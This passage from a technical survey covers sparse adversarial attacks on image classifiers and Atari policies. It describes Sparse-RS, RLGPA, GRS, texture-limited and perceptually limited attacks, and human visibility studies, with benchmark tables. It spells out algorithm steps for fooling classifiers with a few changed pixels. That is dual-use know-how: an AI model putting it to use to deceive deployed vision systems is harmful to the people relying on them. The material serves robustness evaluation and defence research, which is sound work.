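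On ImageNet, Sparse-RS raised the error rates of two standard networks to 98.2% and 95.8% by changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image. PGD0, which has full access to the gradients, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0% on a smaller sample, with 600,000 queries per image compared with 10,000 for Sparse-RS. Many images needed far fewer queries. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made the first network, a VGG, misclassify every image, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

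Croce and colleagues also gave black-box attackers a gradient estimated from small test changes to the input. PGD0 did much worse with the estimate, dropping to 61.4% and 51.8%. A simplified JSMA did slightly better with the estimate than with the true gradient (49.6% against 42.6% on the VGG), which is hard to explain if the true gradient ranks pixels well.

Sparse-RS also showed that a weak evaluation can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Two classifiers for MNIST digits, ABS and Binary ABS, were known for resisting many kinds of attack. Each prediction involves 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times. Computing gradients through all of this takes too much computation, so their original evaluation used only black-box attacks. When allowed to change 12 pixels, the Pointwise attack had caused errors on 31% of images for ABS and 23% for Binary ABS. Sparse-RS raised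 these to 55% and 51%, although on only 100 test images.

### When the classifier returns only a label

Sparse-RS needs the classifier's scores to tell whether a swap helped. If the classifier returns only a label, a change that nearly succeeds gives the same result as one that is far from succeeding. Decision-based sparse attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as a picture of the target class. Almost every pixel differs from the original image at first, and the attack reduces that number by restoring original pixel values while checking that the label stays wrong.

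Pointwise greedily tests one restoration after another. SparseEvo (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) keeps a population of masks that record which pixels are still changed, and evolves them towards fewer pixels. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, argue that neither method settles how many pixels to restore at a time. Restoring large groups saves queries at first, when most changes are redundant, but later a large group is likely to include a change that the attack still needs.

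RLGPA stands for "reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack". A small network, a variant of DQN, chooses among seven actions, each of which pairs a restoration order with a group size. The basic group is 0.2% of the values that still differ, so it shrinks to a single value once 500 remain. One order restores the smallest changes first, another forms random groups and starts with those whose changes are largest, and a third favours values that belonged to successful restorations earlier in the same attack. After each decision, the attack tests up to 32 groups with one query each. It keeps a restoration only if the label stays wrong, then regroups what is left. The network's reward depends on how many values the attack restored, and the network keeps what it learns from one image to the next.

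With 2,000 queries per image on 100 CIFAR-10 images, RLGPA reached the target class on 61% of them while changing at most 1% of the colour values (a sparsity of 0.01), compared with 25% for SparseEvo and 0% for Pointwise. This limit allows changes to 30 of an image's 3,072 values, or ten pixels if all three channels change. On ImageNet, with 20,000 queries and a sparsity of 0.005, RLGPA's targeted success rate was 75.5% on a ResNet-50 and 73.0% on a vision transformer, compared with 29.0% and 15.5% for SparseEvo.

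The advantage depends on the sparsity threshold and the query budget. At a looser CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.05, the gap narrowed to 99% against 95%. With half the queries at that threshold, SparseEvo led 90% to 24%. At a strict ImageNet threshold of 0.001, RLGPA succeeded on only 3.5% of images. A targeted version of the white-box sigma-zero attack, which Zhou and colleagues made for the comparison, succeeded on about 60%.

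Most of the improvement over SparseEvo seems to come from the restoration procedure rather than from learning. Training the network on 40 images did reduce the median number of changed values on 20 separate test images from 165 to 23. But on the 100-image comparison set, its success rate (59%) was not significantly higher than that of a rule that always used the third ordering with the basic group size (57%), or that of a fixed schedule (50%). Forming new groups after each decision mattered far more, since with fixed groups the median rose from 24.5 changed values to 128.

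*SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only attacks from classification to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, and claims to be the first systematic study of that setting.

### Proposals and acceptance rules

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all sparse attacks as versions of local search. The search's current state is the set of changed pixels and their colours. A proposal rule suggests a new state, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search moves to it.

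| Attack | What it uses | Proposal | When it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Gradients | Add the top-ranked pair of pixels | Always |
| Sparse-PGD | Gradients | Gradient step on pixel scores and colours | Always |
| One-pixel attack | Scores | Mix earlier candidates | If the child beats its parent |
| Sparse-RS | Scores | Swap random pixels, with random colours | If the loss falls |
| RLGPA | Label | Restore a group of values | If the label stays wrong |

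CornerSearch fits less well because its combinations do not build on each other. For the other attacks, the table separates using the gradient to suggest a change from also relying on it to decide that the change is an improvement. JSMA and Sparse-PGD do both.

A simple model illustrates how that trust can hurt an attack. Suppose an image has N = 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount. The attacker may change k = 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful. Suppose the gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful, so the attacker is effectively choosing at random.

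If the attacker accepts every step, each set of 20 pixels is no better than a random draw. Such a set contains one helpful pixel on average, and the chance that it contains at least ten is no more than

C(20, 10) · (50/1,024)^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels from 20. That is one success in about 70 million steps.

Now suppose the attacker swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only swaps that lower the margin. If the set already contains j helpful pixels, a swap is an improvement when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels still outside. The chance of this is

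(20 − j)/20 · (50 − j)/1,004

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps on average, the tenth about 45, and the whole search about 300. The proposals are still blind, but each helpful pixel stays in the set, so the attacker can find the ten one by one instead of all at once.

Croce and colleagues had already used this argument to explain why Sparse-RS needs so few queries. They considered a linear model in which each feature is either 0 or 1, and asked how long single swaps take to find k features that all belong to the m most useful ones. With d features in total, the expected number of queries is less than

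k(d − k)(ln k + 2) / (m − k)

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. Finding 50 that are among the best 5,000 takes fewer than 9,000 queries on average, while measuring every weight separately would take about 150,000.

Both calculations assume that the effects of changing pixels add up. If two pixels help only in combination, neither lowers the margin alone, and a search that swaps one pixel at a time will reject both. Sparse-RS partly avoids this problem because its early swaps replace many pixels together. The effects measured on real networks were nearly additive, which also suggests that such pairs rarely determine the outcome, at least at the points the paper tested.

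### Gradient masking and the ensemble

Small changes to the input can still fool a model whose gradients are useless or misleading to an attacker. This problem, called gradient masking, makes the model look robust to any attack that relies on gradients. Researchers usually detect it by also running an attack that doesn't use gradients.

Zhong, Huang and Liu introduced Sparse-AutoAttack in 2024, and it has become the standard evaluation for a fixed pixel budget. It combines the projected and unprojected versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. With 10,000 iterations per attack, running all three takes the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes through the network. Each version of Sparse-PGD accounts for 30,000, because a backward pass counts as two forward passes, and Sparse-RS accounts for 10,000. Later attacks skip images that an earlier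 one has broken.

The attacks in the ensemble fail in different cases because only Sparse-PGD uses the gradient. It accepts every step, so it fails where the gradient is misleading, as it did on the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS avoids this problem but wastes queries where the gradient would have helped. On an adversarially trained ImageNet vision transformer with 50 pixels allowed, it left 40.3% of images correctly classified, while projected Sparse-PGD left 30.5% and the ensemble 28.4%. Neither version of Sparse-PGD is always stronger. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the projected version left 3.7% and the unprojected one 21.9%, but the unprojected version was slightly stronger on several CIFAR-10 models.

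### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

The same 2026 paper combines the two approaches in a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS. It starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels, and then repeats these steps:

1. Score every unchanged pixel by how far the gradient predicts it would lower the margin, and every changed pixel by how much the gradient suggests it contributes now.
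2. Draw pixels to add and pixels to drop at random, favouring high-scoring additions and low-contributing removals.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of its gradient.
4. Run the classifier and keep the swap only if the margin falls.
5. After a rejected swap, leave the pixels involved out of further proposals until the search accepts another swap or runs short of candidates.

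Step 2 draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations from the average. A lower temperature T makes the search follow the ranking more closely. A pixel four standard deviations above average is 55 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at T = 4.

GRS uses a temperature of T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals because its ranking for additions is less accurate. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and true effect was 0.06 to 0.12 for additions and 0.63 to 0.65 for removals. Following the addition ranking closely is also risky because a few pixels have very large scores. On three of those models, a temperature of 2 would in effect restrict the search to two of about 50,000 pixels. With T = 1 for additions, the attack left 13.0%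 and 11.0% of images unbroken on the two models tested, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

Following the ranking loosely also limits the damage when the ranking is misleading. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the pixels that would help score one standard deviation below average. At T = 4, the search proposes them at least 75% as often as a blind search would. At T = 1, this minimum falls to 22%.

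The benchmark covers 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and five ImageNet models. The figures below are robust accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The names in brackets identify the published models, and an asterisk marks a result significantly stronger than the ensemble's.

| Victim | Pixels | Sparse-PGD, better run | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
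| Ordinary training | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary training | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L-infinity training (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6* |
| L-infinity training (Sehwag) | 20 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0* |
| L-infinity training (Cui) | 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4* |
| L-infinity training (Wang) | 20 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1* |
| L-infinity training (XCiT) | 20 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
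| L2 training (Rade) | 20 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| L2 training (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| L2 training (Wang) | 20 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5* |
| L2 training (Rebuffi) | 20 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8* |
| Sparse training (sAT) | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| Sparse training (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0* |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
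| L-infinity training (Salman, ResNet-18) | 50 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| L-infinity training (Salman, ResNet-50) | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| L-infinity training (Wong) | 50 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| L-infinity training (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4* |

GRS was within one point of the ensemble or stronger in 17 of the 18 settings, and significantly stronger in 8. The exception is the L2-trained Sehwag model, where the ensemble left 4.7% and GRS 6.4%. GRS uses 3 units per image, while the ensemble uses up to 7. The ensemble uses all 7 only on images that resist, since it stops early on the others. In timed CIFAR-10 runs, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than running all three members on every image, partly because the official Sparse-RS code is slow.

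Removing one component at a time showed that the acceptance rule matters most. When GRS accepted every proposal, the share of images left unbroken rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 configurations and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. Replacing the gradient's choice of colour with a random one raised it by at most 2.5 points. An attack that accepts every step can still be stronger than GRS without its acceptance rule. On the Gowal model, Sparse-PGD left 9.4% of images unbroken, compared with 26.1% for that version of GRS. Sparse-PGD's pixel scores build up over many steps, which gives it some memory of earlier steps.

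On the sTRADES network, GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing the gradient from its proposals weakened GRS, even though the gradient's rankings are worse than chance on that network. This result remains unexplained. Because GRS needs gradients, it can replace the ensemble in white-box testing, but an attacker who can only query the model cannot use it.

### Robustness figures from weaker attacks

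Robust accuracy, like a published minimum distance, is only an upper bound, and for sparse attacks the bound can be very loose. The sAT network has 75% robust accuracy against Sparse-PGD but 31.9% against the whole ensemble combined with GRS. Networks with ordinary training can also show a large gap between attacks. Croce and Hein found that an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 57.0% accuracy when SparseFool could change ten pixels, but 2.2% against CornerSearch.

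Weak attacks can also give a wrong ranking of models by robustness. With 50 pixels on ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 48.2% of images correctly under PGD0, a higher share than three of the four adversarially trained models did. Under the ensemble, it classified 2.6% correctly, the lowest share of the five models.

Older claims of robustness to a few changed pixels therefore need retesting if they rest on JSMA, SparseFool, PGD0 or Sparse-PGD alone. Even the current robustness figures will probably fall further. On the ImageNet vision transformer, 28.4% of images withstood the ensemble and 26.4% withstood GRS, but only 23.4% withstood both, so each attack broke some images that the other did not.

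## Making the changed pixels hard to see

An attack that limits only the number of changed pixels usually gives them extreme colours, and a few black or bright red dots in a photograph are easy to see. In one of Croce and Hein's examples, changing 0.04% of a photograph's pixels changed the label, but the changes were clearly visible. Smaller changes are harder to see, but each one lowers the margin by less, so the attacker needs more of them. In the six-feature example, the attacker has to change two features if each can move through its whole range, but four if none can move by more than 0.25.

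The simplest compromise combines an L0 limit with an L-infinity limit, so that few pixels change and none changes by much. Croce and Hein tried this with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, and some of the changes were still visible. How visible a change is depends on the surrounding pixels, which a single limit for the whole image ignores. Almost any change shows in a clear sky, but gravel can hide quite a large one. A limit low enough for the sky therefore rules out most of the changes that an attacker could hide in gravel.

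### Tying the limit to the local texture

Croce and Hein's solution is to give every pixel its own limit, computed from its immediate neighbours. In each colour channel, they take the standard deviation of three values: the pixel itself and the pixels to its left and right. They do the same with the pixels above and below, and keep the square root of the smaller result:

σ = √min(σ_across, σ_down)

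In a grey image, the attacker can change a pixel from x to

x + λσ, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ

where κ sets the overall strength. With κ = 0.8, the value they used for MNIST digits, four invented pixels have these limits:

| Patch | Left, centre, right | Above, centre, below | Smaller standard deviation | σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
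| Almost flat | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Textured | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.163 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Vertical edge | 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker cannot change the flat patch at all, but can set the centre pixel of the textured one anywhere between 0.18 and 0.82. The formula uses the smaller standard deviation to protect pixels like the one on the edge. That pixel differs from its left neighbour but matches the pixels above and below it, so changing it would visibly break a straight line. The rule does not protect diagonal edges in this way, because a pixel there can differ from its neighbours in both directions.

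The square root weakens the rule in the almost flat patch. The standard deviation there is 20 times smaller than in the textured patch, but the limit is only about 4.5 times smaller. A change of 0.07 is 18 steps on the 255-step scale, more than twice the common L-infinity budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein chose the square root partly to allow the attacker larger changes. The rule therefore hides changes much better in perfectly uniform areas than in nearly uniform ones, such as a photographed sky, which usually contains a little noise.

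For colour images, the rule multiplies each channel x_j by (1 + λσ_j) instead of adding to it, with the same λ for all three channels. A black pixel cannot change because all its channels are zero. If σ_j is 0.4 in every channel and λ is 0.4, the colour (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) becomes about (0.70, 0.46, 0.23), which is brighter but has the same hue.

The attacker now controls one number per pixel, λ, instead of three. CornerSearch, the query-based attack, therefore needs to test only two versions of each colour pixel, with λ = κ and λ = −κ, instead of eight. σ-PGD adapts PGD0 to the same rule. It finds the permitted λ that brings each pixel closest to the colour produced by the gradient step, then chooses its k pixels as PGD0 does.

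These limits make the attacks much weaker. With ten pixels of any colour, CornerSearch cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2%. With 100 pixels under the texture rule, CornerSearch cut accuracy only to 52.4% and σ-PGD to 27.6%. On MNIST with 50 pixels, CornerSearch cut it to 80.4% and σ-PGD to 49.2%.

σ-PGD, the stronger attack, also produced more visible changes at the same κ. Croce and Hein say this is probably because it always changes as many pixels as it is allowed to and sometimes pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Lowering κ made the changes harder to see but reduced the success rate. The texture rule limits each pixel separately, so it cannot prevent a conspicuous pattern across several pixels.

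Duhme and colleagues use several scores to measure how smooth a perturbation is, one of which measures how much blurring changes the perturbation. Blurring changes an isolated dot a lot and a gentle gradient hardly at all. In their experiments, Lp limits with p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparsity and smoothness. But these scores depend only on the perturbation, so the same change gets the same score whether it is in the sky or in gravel.

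### Searching under both limits

The texture rule uses only a pixel's closest neighbours. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, object that this ignores the content of the picture. They train a network to give each pixel a distortion value between 0 and 1 that predicts how visible a change there will be. During training, they add random noise of up to 8/255 to the picture, multiplied by one minus the distortion value, and a second network learns to distinguish noisy pictures from clean ones. The first network learns to assign high values where noise would be obvious. A small penalty on the values discourages it from assigning 1 everywhere, which would remove the noise altogether.

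GreedyFool then looks for the lowest pixel count under an L-infinity limit:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin and multiply it by a weight for each pixel. The weight is 0 for the 30% of pixels with the highest distortion values, 1 for the lowest 25%, and in between for the rest.
2. Add the pixels with the largest results to the set and update every pixel in the set. Repeat until the label changes.
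3. Restore pixels one at a time, starting with the smallest changes, and keep each restoration that leaves the image misclassified.

On ImageNet, GreedyFool changed a median of 27 pixels when there was no limit on how much each pixel could change, and 222.5 when the limit was 10/255. SparseFool needed 80.5 and 615. The distortion map is less convincing when the limit is loose, because the training noise never exceeded 8/255 and places that hide faint noise may not hide a large change such as a white dot.

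Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, put the count into the objective as a price w on every changed colour value:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + w‖δ‖₀ subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 0.05 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here L is low when the classifier outputs the target class t. A homotopy algorithm solves a series of gradually changing problems, starting each from the previous solution. This one starts with a penalty on changes so high that changing nothing is best, then lowers the penalty until the attack succeeds. After each gradient step, a value stays changed only if its gain, the same quantity PGD0 uses to rank pixels, exceeds a threshold proportional to w.

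Because the problem is not convex, slightly lowering the penalty for changing values can suddenly make the attack change thousands more. Zhu and colleagues therefore cap the number of new values it can change per round. If the average change is well below 0.05, the attack also increases the changes it has already made before adding many more values. Without these two controls, the average number of values changed in targeted attacks on ImageNet rose from 2,889 to 16,343.

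In untargeted attacks, the homotopy attack changed an average of 72 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image and 387 of the 268,203 in an ImageNet image, while GreedyFool changed 116 and 1,128. Most of the homotopy attack's changes were close to the size limit, and their average size was above 0.04. SAPF, an earlier attack, changed 352 values on CIFAR-10 by an average of about 0.017. The two attacks' changes had almost the same L2 size, 0.367 and 0.365, although SAPF changed nearly five times as many values. The homotopy attack is slow. A targeted attack on an ImageNet image took 517 seconds, compared with 71 for GreedyFool.

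Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, split the perturbation into a mask s and a set of changes p, much as Sparse-PGD does. The untargeted version is

maximise L(x + s · p, y) subject to Σ s_i ≤ k, 0 ≤ s_i ≤ 1 and |p_i| ≤ ε

The mask can take fractional values, so the set of permitted masks and the set of permitted changes are both convex. The attack uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which treats the loss as linear near the current point and finds the best permitted point under that assumption. For the mask, this point has ones at the k most useful positions and zeros elsewhere. For the changes, every value is ε or −ε. The algorithm then moves part of the way towards that point. Any point between two permitted points is also permitted, so no projection is needed. The attack also shortens its step until the loss improves, which Sparse-PGD does not do.

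In targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 network for ImageNet, SAIF succeeded on 90.3% of images when it could change 3,000 colour values by up to 10/255 each. The homotopy attack succeeded on 58.3% and GreedyFool on 3.0%. The comparison on a ResNet-50 is less reliable because the homotopy attack scored 0% in every setting, even when it could change 2,000 values by any amount. That looks more like a problem with the set-up than a weak attack. Imtiaz and colleagues call SAIF's images highly imperceptible, but in some of their illustrations 400 colour values can change by up to 100/255, or 39% of the full range.

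The newest of these methods is ATOS, which Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, designed to count groups of values rather than single ones:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + a · Σ_g (1 − exp(−‖δ_g‖₂² / 2s²)) + b · M(δ)

The sum runs over groups g, and M is a smooth substitute for the largest change. As the attack shrinks s, each term in the sum approaches 1 if anything in the group has changed and stays at 0 otherwise. If each group is the three channels of one pixel, the sum counts changed pixels. If the groups are overlapping squares, the changes cluster in a few regions. Clustering mainly helps show which parts of the picture matter to the classifier. Heshmati and colleagues consider scattered pixels harder to see.

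Several of these papers report counts both with and without control of the size, so the extra pixels needed for fainter changes are easy to read off:

| Attack and victim | Size unrestricted | Size controlled | Largest change when controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool, ImageNet | 27 pixels | 222.5 pixels | 0.04 |
| Homotopy, ImageNet Inception-v3 | not reported | 387 values | 0.05 |
| SAIF, ImageNet Inception-v3 (targeted) | 600 values | 5,000 values | 0.04 |
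| ATOS, ImageNet ResNet-152 | 98 pixels | 739 pixels | 0.02 |
| ATOS, ImageNet vision transformer | 211 pixels | 459 pixels | 0.02 |
| ATOS, CIFAR-10 | 6 pixels | 48 pixels | 0.03 |

GreedyFool's figures are medians, while SAIF's are the smallest tested budgets at which every attack succeeded. The units also differ between pixels and colour values, of which each pixel has three, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. Within a row, controlling the size of the changes raised the count about eightfold in four of the five cases, but only doubled it on the vision transformer.

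All of these methods treat a small L-infinity size as a sign that people will not notice the perturbation. Heshmati and colleagues conclude that almost all of ATOS's clustered perturbations are imperceptible because the largest change averages below 0.07, or about 18 steps out of 255, even for the hardest target class. They did not test whether viewers could see the changes.

### Distances based on human vision

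Some attacks replace the pixel norm with CIEDE2000, a standard measure of colour difference computed in the CIELAB colour space. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, between 1 and 2 it is visible on close examination, between 2 and 10 it is visible at a glance, and above 10 the colours look different.

These thresholds apply to a pair of colours, but an attack needs one number for the whole image, so it accumulates the differences over all pixels. A total of 100 could come from invisible differences across the image or from a single pixel of a completely different colour. For a sparse attack, the largest difference at any pixel would be more informative.

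The CIEDE2000 formula is also hard to optimise. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses ordinary distance in CIELAB instead, because CIEDE2000's complicated non-convex operations add to the computation.

Attacks tend to do best on the measure they minimise. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared three attacks on ImageNet, all with success rates of at least 98%. PerC-AL, which minimises colour distance, had a total colour distance of 90.6, against 152.5 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But PerC-AL changed the image's low frequencies (its broad shapes and shading) more than twice as much as Carlini and Wagner's attack did, by 1.59 against 0.67. The paper's own attack, which concentrates on fine detail, had a low-frequency change of 0.06 and a colour distance of 124.3.

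LPIPS compares whole images rather than single pixels. It passes both images through a neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal features:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

where φ(x) is the list of features for image x. An attacker can then maximise the loss while keeping d below a limit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested two attacks of this kind on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The workers saw pairs of images and said whether they were the same or different. With features from AlexNet, an early image classifier, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network did better than L2. At a given level of visibility, the two LPIPS attacks were the strongest of those compared.

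The five other types of attack in that study limited the L-infinity or L2 size of the change, altered JPEG compression, shifted pixels or changed colours across the image. None limited the pixel count, so the correlation may not hold for attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In its behavioural study, no pixel norm fitted human perception, and neither did several alternatives, including a distance based on a deep network's features. The L3 norm, which sparse attacks don't use, came closest among the measures tested.

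### Tests with human viewers

Few papers on sparse attacks test whether people notice the changes. Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants for their study of JSMA, but asked them to recognise digits rather than spot alterations, and people can still recognise a "7" covered in white dots. In the part that varied the strength of the changes, 203 participants recognised 96% of the samples as digits and gave the correct digit for 95%.

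Most tests of visibility concern attacks that change the whole image by up to ε per colour value. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) showed 36 people 31 pairs of original and attacked images side by side and asked them to rate the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for ε up to 8/255 and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. An average a little under 2 could still mean that most viewers saw some difference.

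Changes are harder to spot for a viewer who never sees the original image. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, participants judged 50 images, half of them attacked. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at ε = 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret without the share of clean images flagged by mistake, because 42% would be little better than guessing if participants also flagged 40% of the clean images. Their accuracy on clean images fell at 8/255.

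The same paper compared four attacks, all with ε = 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked images, ten from each method, and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, the percentages show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, but not how often people would notice them.

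*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested whether the L1 norm matches people's judgments of which changes are small. Twenty participants saw a source image with up to 20 altered versions and chose the five closest to it. Their choices were more consistent with one another than with the L1 ranking, differing by less than one image on average between participants and by more than one from the ranking.

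Researchers could measure how noticeable sparse attacks are by adapting a survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). Each participant judges ten pictures in five versions, one clean and four perturbed at strengths (ε) from 1/255 to 8/255. Replacing the four strengths with different numbers of changed pixels would show how many pixels can change before people notice, and the clean versions would give the false-alarm rate.

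### Small norms and visible changes

A small norm does not guarantee an invisible change. The attack that changed 0.04% of a photograph's pixels had a tiny L0 count but was easy to see. Limiting the size of each change as well did not solve the problem. Croce and Hein found visible changes on plain backgrounds even when no colour value moved by more than 0.05. The four attacks with ε = 16/255 had the same L-infinity limit, but participants picked images from one of them almost three times as often as images from the two least noticeable.

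Changes with large pixel norms can also be hard to see. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that minimises perceptual colour distance. Its changes had larger pixel norms but reportedly remained imperceptible. A more extreme case is a fabric with alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. This makes the L0 count and the L-infinity size as large as they can be, but the fabric looks almost the same.

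An attack with a higher L0 count can be harder to see. Croce and Hein also ran their attack under the texture rule on the photograph where changes to 0.04% of the pixels were obvious. This time it changed 2.7% of the pixels, and they judged the result imperceptible.

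## What changes when each action affects later observations

An attack on a classifier ends once the label changes, but a policy keeps acting after a wrong action, and that action affects what it observes next. The first attacks on policies did not account for this. Huang and colleagues attacked every frame of an episode and treated each one as a separate classification problem.

### Attacking every frame

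The loss J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to its preferred action, which stands in for the correct label. Raising J makes that action less likely. For each frame, the attack takes one step with the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇J)

The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The L2 version moves the pixels along the gradient. The L1 version is sparse because it pushes only the pixels with the largest gradients to an extreme value, until it reaches the limit on total change. DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities to compute the attack, but the victim still took the action with the highest Q-value.

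They tested four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command) and three training methods: DQN, A3C and TRPO (a predecessor of PPO). For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random starting points, kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes.

In many cases, an L-infinity limit of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The L1 attack did the most damage at a matched budget, often by changing only a few pixels. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to the L-infinity attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Ten episodes is a small sample, and some combinations of game and method had only one policy that was good enough, so the ranking of training methods is less certain than the finding that the policies are generally vulnerable.

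The attacks also worked without access to the policy under attack. Huang and colleagues computed changes on one policy and applied them to another that had learned the same game. This did less damage than attacking a policy directly, especially when the two policies came from different training methods, but the damage was still large for most games. For the L1 attack, a difference in training method had almost no effect in most combinations. One possible reason is that a false ball misleads any policy that follows the ball, while the effect of faint changes to every pixel depends on the details of one network.

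Later attacks on every frame were stronger. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) took ten gradient steps per frame instead of one, with a limit of 1/255. The average score of a DQN policy fell from 21 to −21 (the worst possible score) in Pong, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

### Lost return instead of a wrong label

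These results show that an attacker who can change every frame can ruin a policy's score, but they give little information about which changes lowered it. When the Pong ball is travelling towards the opponent, the victim can make a wrong move and correct it before the ball comes back. Changing the output would count as a success against a classifier, but here the return stays the same. A wrong move just before the ball arrives may lose the point.

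An attacker who wants to change few frames has to find the ones that matter. In an episode of L frames, each frame can be attacked or left alone, so there are 2^L choices. For 1,000 frames this is about 10^301. Even with the number of attacked frames fixed at ten, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 choices, nearly as many as there are ways to choose ten pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues wrote the problem as

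minimise R(s_1 + b_1δ_1, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L) subject to b_t ∈ {0, 1} and Σ b_t ≤ Γ

where R is the expected return, b_t switches the attack on or off at frame t, and Γ is the largest number of attacked frames. They call it a mixed integer program, since it combines on/off choices with continuous ones, and note that such problems are difficult to solve. Researchers still use this kind of budget. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), on attacks against driving policies, also limits the number of changed steps to Γ, but maximises a discounted reward for the attacker, which favours attacks that succeed early.

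The attacker cannot list the frames in advance and then choose which to attack, because each choice changes the frames that follow. For example, s_2 depends on what the victim did after seeing the first frame, whether or not that frame was attacked. The formula resembles the one for choosing pixels in an image, but an image is complete before the attack begins.

Attacking every frame can even be worse for the attacker than attacking only some of them. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a small grid with a reward of +1 in one square and −1 in another. The victim can reach either reward square only by moving right from one particular square. An attack that discourages the victim's preferred action on every frame makes it less likely to move right there, and so partly protects it from the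 bad square. The best attacker would leave that frame alone and attack afterwards.

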